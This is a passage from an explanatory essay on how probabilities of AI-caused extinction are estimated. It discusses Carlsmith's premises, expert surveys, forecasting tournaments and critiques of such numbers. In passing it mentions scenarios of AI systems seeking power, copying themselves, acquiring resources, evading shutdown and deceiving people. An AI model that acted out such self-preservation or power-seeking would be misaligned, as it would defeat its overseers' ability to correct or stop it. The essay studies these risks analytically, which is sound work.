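Premise 2 of the charge requires a testable procedure for moving a scenario from possible to probable. One reasonable requirement is that different people who follow the procedure get similar answers, and neither method meets it. A single researcher using reference classes got figures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the result of a chain depends on the credences people assign to its premises.

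The methods better meet another requirement, that observations should be able to change the estimate. Anyone can check how many large animals died out after humans arrived, and a correction would change the estimate. There is no comparable way to check whether AI belongs in that class of cases. For asteroids, observations have already changed the estimate. Ord puts the chance of a collision with a very large one a hundred times lower for this century than for an average century, because of what astronomers' searches have found.

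Several of Carlsmith's premises can be checked by observation. He chose the year 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true, and some steps should be settled much earlier. If everyone agreed in 2035 that systems of the kind he describes were affordable, the probability of premise 1 would rise from 65% to 100% and the overall figure from 5.1% to 7.9%, if nothing else changed. If the first four premises had come true, including the trillion dollars of damage, the risk would depend only on premises 5 and 6 and would be 38%. If companies used such systems everywhere for twenty years and no system made a serious attempt to seize power, the probability of premise 4 would have to fall sharply.

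*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into related claims and looks for evidence on some of them. One claim is that AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this claim before any catastrophe occurs.

But he says the premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market. Two observers in 2035 might disagree about whether a system "plans", or whether safe systems are "much harder" to build. Even if observations settled the first four premises, the 40% for premise 5 would still be a judgement about a struggle that has never taken place.

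Carlsmith's 5% is best described as a disciplined opinion with some testable parts. Critics can dispute a specific premise, and Carlsmith is committed to changing his mind if certain things happen, neither of which is true of a bare "it could happen." With reference classes, the data are closer to testable, but the choice of comparison is closer to opinion. Neither method gives a critic who started at one in a million a compelling reason to move to 5%, but the critic now has to say which of the six premises is nearly impossible, or which past cases make the risk so small.

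## Asking experts and forecasters

Carlsmith divided his estimate carefully, but each part was still one person's opinion. Researchers can instead ask many people and give more weight to those whose past forecasts were accurate. To find out who was accurate, they need a way to score a probability once they know what happened.

### How to score a forecast

The usual method is the Brier score. Let *p* be the forecast probability of an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

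(*p* − *o*)²

which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for the worst possible one. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, she scores 0.3², or 0.09. If it stays dry, she scores 0.7², or 0.49. Researchers average the scores over many questions, because a good forecaster can be unlucky on any one of them. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

The method also rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound decisive, it is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

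Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, and even in 2100 the scores will be of very little use. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%. Unless extinction happens, in which case nobody will be left to score them, the two forecasters' squared errors will be about 0.0009 and 0.00001, a difference far smaller than the errors both make on ordinary questions. Waiting a few years helps even less. Someone who in 2022 gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the period, gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2026, so four years without one should hardly change anyone's view.

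### What AI researchers answer

The best-known surveys on the subject come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, where Katja Grace has led four rounds since 2016. The group writes to every author it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, for which the group wrote to around 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Among other things, it asked them how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Researchers later put the same question to 241 language models.

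AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

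The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers give very high answers. If five people say 1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18.6%. The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks. Someone who thinks any of the five might be right, and has no idea which, should use the mean, for the same reason as the insurer in the earlier example.

The median doubled in a year, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, had already given at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the later round the share was 51%. A modest shift was enough to raise the median to 10%, while the mean rose by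 only about two percentage points.

Researchers can give a high probability of disaster without expecting one. In 2023, 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Although researchers agreed that there is a risk, they disagreed about policy. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

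### The wording of the question

AI Impacts gives different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups to see whether the wording matters. The extinction question has three versions. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the version about future AI advances in general, 10% for the one specifically about people's inability to control future AI systems, and 5% for the one about the next 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats medians of at least 5% on every version as evidence that the result is robust.

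The figures are similar, but their order is impossible. Losing control of an AI system is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. People made the same mistake about Linda when they judged "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller". Different people answered each version of the question, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but at least one of the group's answers must be wrong. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome more convincing.

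Wording has a much larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers have moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. But in 2024 the group also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the corresponding date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the two dates should be 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts researchers don't fully understand the gap either.

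The extinction question also combines two outcomes, human extinction and a world in which people survive but have no say in how it is run. A respondent may answer 10% while thinking mainly of the second. AI Impacts acknowledges this weakness and has some evidence that respondents assign only a small part of the total to literal extinction. Quoting the survey as "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore overstates what the researchers said.

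### Who didn't answer

When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who see no danger may never have opened the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of one of the field's main professional associations, declined to take part for a related reason. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he had read the questions and that many of them took the point of view of people worried about existential risk.

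AI Impacts has good answers to part of this concern. To avoid attracting only people with strong opinions, it paid participants and mentioned just "the future of AI progress" in its invitation. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Its most useful check was to look separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to be campaigners, and their median was also 5%.

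That check makes it hard to attribute the result to activists. But if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not depend much on expertise. They may be repeating a number they have heard, or choosing one that sounds cautious.

Whatever the non-respondents think, some people who work on AI are worried. In the latest round, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question, or about 760 researchers, put the probability at 10% or more. Grace regards showing this as one of the main reasons for doing the survey, and she describes the probabilities themselves as rough estimates that nobody should consider highly reliable.

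The survey also does not show that extinction is researchers' greatest worry. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The results are compatible, because a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about something that is already happening.

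### A tournament about extinction

A survey records people's first answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament to test whether people would become more accurate and agree more if they had months to argue and could win money. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Roughly half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

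The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they could read another team's reasons and revise their forecasts again.

FRI could reward accuracy on questions that would be resolved within a few years. For more distant questions, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers and offered prizes for reasons that helped others. These predictions are useful for measuring how well people understand their opponents, but someone can accurately predict an opinion that is wrong.

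In FRI's *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%, compared with 6% for the experts.

The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to a consensus, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not reach one. The experts gave higher figures for most of the risks, and months of discussion barely reduced the gap.

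If two people start from the same probabilities and trust each other's evidence, sharing that evidence should bring their estimates closer together. When it doesn't, they may have started from different probabilities, or they may not trust each other's judgement. A superforecaster can answer any alarming argument by saying that clever arguments for disaster have usually been wrong. An AI expert can reply that superforecasters don't know enough about AI to tell whether this argument is different.

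### A change of format

FRI also tested members of the public, and the result should worry anyone who quotes a survey. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in percentages, a drop that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 15 million.

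Both formats influence people's answers. A box for entering a percentage encourages whole numbers, and 1% can feel like the lowest answer that isn't "no". A comparison with lightning strikes encourages people to think in odds of one in hundreds of thousands. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate before they saw the question and made one up using whatever cues it provided.

AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its results. A researcher who really believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, which can hardly be rounded versions of a tiny probability. And if people meant much smaller numbers than they wrote, those who had thought hard about the subject should have given lower answers, but theirs were similar to other respondents' or slightly higher.

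These are reasonable arguments, and as far as AI Impacts knows, the effect has appeared only once. But nobody has shown that AI researchers are immune to it. Someone could repeat FRI's experiment with them fairly cheaply, asking half to answer in percentages and half as "1 in X". If the two groups' medians were within a factor of two or three of each other, the surveys would deserve considerably more trust.

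### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, FRI could score 38 of the tournament's questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This is mildly surprising, since one might have expected superforecasters to do better because of their forecasting records, or experts to do better because they knew more about the subjects.

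Both groups underestimated AI progress. Tournament participants forecast how well AI systems would do by 2025 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance to the result that AI systems achieved on MATH and 25% to the one on MMLU, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 7%. The forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, were further off. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, which resulted in Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

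The experts made smaller errors on these questions, but FRI found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how much long-run risk they saw. Its comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction.

The result means that nobody can use this tournament to claim that the better forecasters agree with them about long-run risk. It doesn't prove that short-run accuracy is irrelevant to long-run risk, because a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed with 38 questions.

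### Where the disagreement lies

FRI's next project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find out why they disagreed. In this kind of study, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents design the questions together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the "sceptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how far apart experts and forecasters are in general.

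One might expect the sceptics to believe that powerful AI is far away. They didn't. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important work by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. In the earlier notation, both sides gave almost the same P(B), the probability that someone builds the machine. Dividing each group's overall risk by its P(B) gives a rough value for the other factor, the probability of catastrophe if the machine exists:

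| | P(B) | Overall risk | Implied risk given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 88% | 20% | about 23% |
| Sceptical | 90% | 0.12% | about 0.13% |

Dividing one median by another isn't exact, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. Even if the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of the overall risk would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what would happen after it arrived.

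The two sides then spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions should narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides by about one percentage point.

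The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. So the sceptics took the possibility of disaster seriously, but they expected the world to change more slowly and thought that people would have time to respond. Critics of an intelligence explosion argue the same.

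### The 2026 panel

The tournament could score people only once, several years later. FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys a large group of experts and compares their answers with what happens. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI laboratories.

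The experts also disagree widely among themselves, which a median does not show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 question about whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave this a probability of 81% or more, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

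FRI asked the panel about a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and at first reported the answer as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. A reader pointed out that the experts had answered a different question. According to a comment under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the corrected report says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matches that scenario. Because the description is vague, an expert could expect about a quarter of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario whatever happens, while giving it almost no chance of being the right one. FRI uses such questions because they will have a clear answer, but they measure forecasts of the panel's opinions rather than the probability of the scenario.

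In spring 2026, FRI also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This outcome is easier to define than "disempowerment", but it differs from extinction, so estimates for the two aren't interchangeable. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, called FRI's surveys the best attempt it knew of to answer such questions, but added that nobody really knows.

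### How the choice of people changes the number

Put side by side, the estimates cover a very wide range:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% |
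| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or disempowerment | 40–60% |

The outcomes differ, but that can't explain most of the range. The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted its question from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The first possible reason the study lists is that the audience had selected itself, since people who think AI is harmless are less likely to attend an event about extinction. Other possible reasons include small changes to the question and the progress of AI since 2023.

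Selection also affects the experts, because people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Employees of AI companies have a different bias, since people who think the work is too dangerous may leave or never apply. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Two of them, Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda, put the chance of extinction at about 50% and at 10% or more, respectively. But the organisation that conducted the interviews approached people through its own contacts, and it says the sample isn't representative.

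AI Impacts avoids most of this by writing to everyone who published in certain venues. But frontier AI companies now publish less there, so the survey probably under-represents the people who know the newest systems best. Nobody knows whether including them would raise or lower the figure.

### From next year's test scores to 2100

A forecasting record gives reason to trust someone on similar questions. The superforecasters earned theirs on events a few months or years away, so they quickly found out when they were wrong and could improve. The AI experts have no comparable record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that, however much they know about AI systems, nobody can check how well they predict AGI, because it hasn't happened.

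Some of what forecasters learn in the short run does carry over. If people have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI improves, they should probably expect powerful AI sooner than they used to, which is a well-supported correction to the timing of P(B). Earlier arrival may also raise the risk once such AI exists, because people would have less time to prepare. But the two sides of the adversarial collaboration disagreed about how much it raises that risk, and mathematics benchmarks don't test whether people could keep control of a system that was better than they were at almost everything.

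Forecasters could also show that they handle small probabilities well, but this would take many questions. Suppose one person tends to give rare disasters a 3% chance and another gives the same disasters 0.38%. After ten independent questions, the most likely result on either view is that no disaster has happened, which would favour the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.3. After a hundred questions without a disaster, the ratio would be about 14. A large collection of questions on bank failures, coups and dam collapses could therefore show whether superforecasters' low numbers are generally better than experts' higher ones. That would be good evidence about how both groups judge rare disasters, but applying it to AI raises the reference-class problem again, because AI may be a different kind of danger.

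Readers have to decide whom to believe. Someone who trusts the tournament's two groups equally can average 0.38% and 3% to get 1.7%. Someone who thinks the superforecasters are nine times as likely to be right gets 0.64%. Both figures are far too high to count as Pascalian probabilities, though they are far below the 20% or 50% that some worried experts give. A reader who puts the risk below 0.38% disagrees with both groups and needs a better reason than the fact that experts are often wrong, because that applies to reassuring experts too.

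But this kind of averaging can't remove an error that all the respondents share, for example because they have read the same books. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting rare and unprecedented events. The tournament's record doesn't refute them, because participants' accuracy about 2025 didn't correlate with their views of 2100.

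## What a probability for an unprecedented event is worth

Averaging forecasts helps only if the forecasts contain some information about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasts of extinction by AI contain very little. They don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them for their own decisions, but they do object when a government uses them to limit what people may do, for example by restricting the open release of AI models. The government owes an explanation to the people harmed by such a rule, and it can't give one if the forecaster can't explain the forecast.

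### Where the numbers come from

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgment backed by a good record.

Past cases are a better guide to some events than to others. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might differ by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit to failed negotiations or to withdrawals from treaties. Extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. That goes too far, because such comparisons can still reveal the assumptions behind a high estimate. But Freitas-Groff's very wide range of results supports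 their main point that the estimate depends largely on the choice of cases.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as many computations as a human brain, but this is much less certain and has no bearing on whether people could keep control. Cosmos Institute makes a similar point by comparing AI with the Covid pandemic, when hospital data went into models that researchers could check against actual deaths. Laboratory findings about deceptive AI systems are also real data, but no tested model connects them to a probability of extinction.

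Without cases or theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. In the 2022 extinction tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave a probability of 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor examined forecasters' reasons and found ordinary speculation. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

They argue that even a good forecasting record can't show whose judgment to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the exact forecaster is better, and about a hundred million with another common scoring rule. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit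 of overestimating small risks.

That conclusion depends on the mix of questions. The two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred, so nearly all the questions do nothing to distinguish them. A few hundred questions about rare disasters alone, like the collection suggested earlier for comparing superforecasters with experts, could reveal the habit, but they wouldn't show whether skill with those questions carries over to AI.

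Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and among those who work on AI safety, a high number can be a sign of commitment. They add that under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving a probability of zero to something that then happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster will report the top of her range. This argument is weaker because, as they note in a footnote, she gets the best expected score under these rules by reporting the mean of her range, and someone who has to bet should use the mean anyway.

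They leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That is a political judgment, and someone who never agreed to be exposed to the risk could say the burden falls on the companies building the systems.

### Does refusing to give a number avoid one?

Defenders of the estimates usually reply that a government has to choose some policy, and that any policy makes sense only if certain probabilities are assumed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to rely on either. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to working with rough and contested probabilities.

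The implicit number is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a programme costs $8 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. A government that is willing to spend $1 million to save a life should pay for it if the baseline risk *r* satisfies

*r* × 0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million > $8 billion

which is true whenever *r* is above 1 in 100,000. If the government says that the risk is unknowable and turns the programme down, it acts as though the risk were lower than that.

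The refusal reveals only an upper limit, and the government may have other reasons for it, such as believing that the programme would remove a millionth of the risk instead of a tenth, or that it would violate people's rights. The baseline is also hard to define. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that we can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product, so it is unclear what "doing nothing more" would mean. The reader thinks this makes probabilities useless here, but a government can still ask how the risk would differ under two specific laws.

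The reply also doesn't show that anyone's stated number is reliable, since people can be forced to bet without knowing the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still say that publishing "10%" misleads people, because the same figure means different things to different readers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would want a number about a thousand times lower before using that term.

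The reply is a stronger objection to their advice. They tell governments not to restrict AI development and say restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Another reader asks how they can know this if forecasts about the subject are so unreliable. They left their argument for this claim to a later essay, but it will have to estimate how restrictions change the risk, and that estimate will have no better track record than the ones they reject.

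### Why evidence may not bring people together

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that even perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power would disagree about the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. The essay defines a probability as "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers agree on how orbits work and each new observation narrows the estimate, but people disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe in the first place.

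The argument has four main steps:

1. Each framework makes some futures simple to describe and others complicated, much as a task may need a short program in one programming language and a long one in another. Reasoners who prefer simple explanations halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit it takes to state. Someone who thinks in terms of machines with the wrong goals will therefore start by favouring dangerous futures, and someone who thinks in terms of institutions that adapt will favour safe ones.
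2. Dangerous and safe hypotheses both fit what has happened so far, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1 and the starting odds hardly change. The author calls this "evidential screening".
3. Averaging over many hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because changing the framework changes the weight of whole groups of hypotheses at once.
4. New evidence may even push people apart. If an AI system finds a large number of unknown security holes, one person sees abilities outrunning control, and another sees a warning that will lead to better regulation. If more than half of the evidence widens the gap, the two may never agree.

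Invented figures show how the second and third steps work. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 50% on one group of hypotheses and 1% on another. Anna's framework favours the dangerous group by 8 to 1, and Ben's favours the safe group by 8 to 1. Their overall estimates depend on how strongly the evidence supports the dangerous group:

| Likelihood ratio for the dangerous group | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate |
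|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 6% |
| 2 | 47% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

Strong evidence would make Anna's and Ben's probabilities converge, but according to the essay, they won't get any before a catastrophe. Some probabilities are still better than others. Each framework can be translated into the other with a fixed overhead, which limits how far apart the starting odds can be.

The author also raises a problem with definitions. If an existential catastrophe is a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, nobody can confirm one by watching for any finite time, because people might recover later. A program that simulates futures has to stop somewhere and classify each one, so it will get some of them wrong. A more elaborate definition would reduce the errors but depend more on the framework of whoever wrote it. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures for "existential catastrophe",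 but not figures for "every human is dead by 2100", which has a fixed date.

The second step is the weakest, because the mathematics assumes that the evidence fits both groups of hypotheses equally well and doesn't show that it does. According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting odds unchanged. That is believable if the AI stays weak. But anyone who thinks a superintelligence would soon kill everyone must consider a thousand years of living safely beside one very unlikely, so those years would be overwhelming evidence against that view.

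The author's own remedy also assumes that useful evidence can exist. Under it, opponents would agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. But even the best questions that the Forecasting Research Institute's two opposing groups found would barely have narrowed the gap between them. Evidential screening therefore seems to describe the present dispute fairly well, though the screening needn't be permanent.

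A non-canonical probability can also be good enough for a decision. Anna's 45% and Ben's 6% are far apart, but both are thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000, the probability at which the $8 billion programme becomes worthwhile.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any estimate that comes from an argument has another weakness, which is that the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

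P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that the report puts this at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we think that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The result is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

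or just over 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

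Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat inside the planet. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

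Mistakes also happen in arguments about the end of the world. A safety study for an American particle collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would make the chance of some error about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the risk is higher, and when they corrected this one, the estimate fell to less than 1 in a trillion per year.

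The formula has the greatest effect on extreme claims, in both directions:

| Probability if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |
| 10% | 1 in 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 99% | 1 in 5 | 5% | 80% |

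The second row is closer to a confident dismissal of AI risk. Arguments that superintelligence is impossible or would be harmless rest on disputed ideas about minds and economies, so putting the chance of a flaw at only 1 in 10 is generous to them. A more extreme probability adds nothing when the argument behind it could easily be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of CERN's collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is any realistic chance that the analysis is mistaken, 10⁻⁴⁰ is no more reassuring than 10⁻²⁰.

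The last row covers the argument that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone. Anyone who argues this needs to be right about how training shapes an AI's goals, how quickly its abilities grow and whether people could correct it. A reader who finds the argument convincing but thinks it has a 1 in 5 chance of being flawed should lower their estimate from 99% to 80%. If they think the chance is 1 in 2, their estimate should be 52%.

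Finding independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the effect. The safety analysis of CERN's collider did this by arguing that any black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, uncharged ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent reasons for dismissing AI risk each have a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 100.

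Critics may say this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks balance, much as rival gods do in Pascal's wager. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the first example rises from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

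For AI, the third column of the table is the hardest to fill in. It requires the probability we would assign to the danger without the argument against it, which the formula can't supply and which people disagree about more than anything else. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad criticises people who try to win such disputes by saying that a claim must deserve at least 1%. His example is the hypothesis that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be far safer afterwards. If someone has given reasons to think a claim is very improbable, repeating that it might be true adds no evidence for it. The possibility of a mistake is a good reason to avoid a figure as low as 1 in a billion, but it doesn't justify raising the figure to 1 in 100.

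### Choosing with a range

If no single number is defensible, a decision-maker can use an imprecise probability, which is a range of credences held in place of one figure. Suppose that a minister thinks the risk of AI killing everyone is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. She can fund a programme that removes a tenth of the risk, which would save between 800,000 and 80 million lives in expectation. Or she can spend the money on health care, which would save a known number of lives:

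| Lives saved by health care | Better choice if the risk is 0.1% | Better choice if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | The programme | The programme |
| 2 million | Health care | The programme |
| 100 million | Health care | Health care |

In the top and bottom rows, she can decide without knowing where in the range the true risk lies. In the middle row, her decision depends on whether the risk is above 0.25%, the point at which the programme becomes the better choice. Her advisers don't need to agree on anything more precise.

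If they can't agree even on that, she needs a further rule. She might go by the low end, go by the high end, or treat both choices as acceptable. The last option can lead her to turn down a certain profit. Suppose someone offers her two bets on an event she considers 0.1% to 10% likely. One costs $5 and pays $100 if the event happens. The other costs $92 and pays $100 if it doesn't. Each bet loses on average at one end of her range, so she may refuse both. But together they cost $97 and are certain to pay $100.

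The ends of the range also need justification. If the minister lowered the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 0.01%, the programme might save only 80,000 lives, and the top row of the table would also be undecided.

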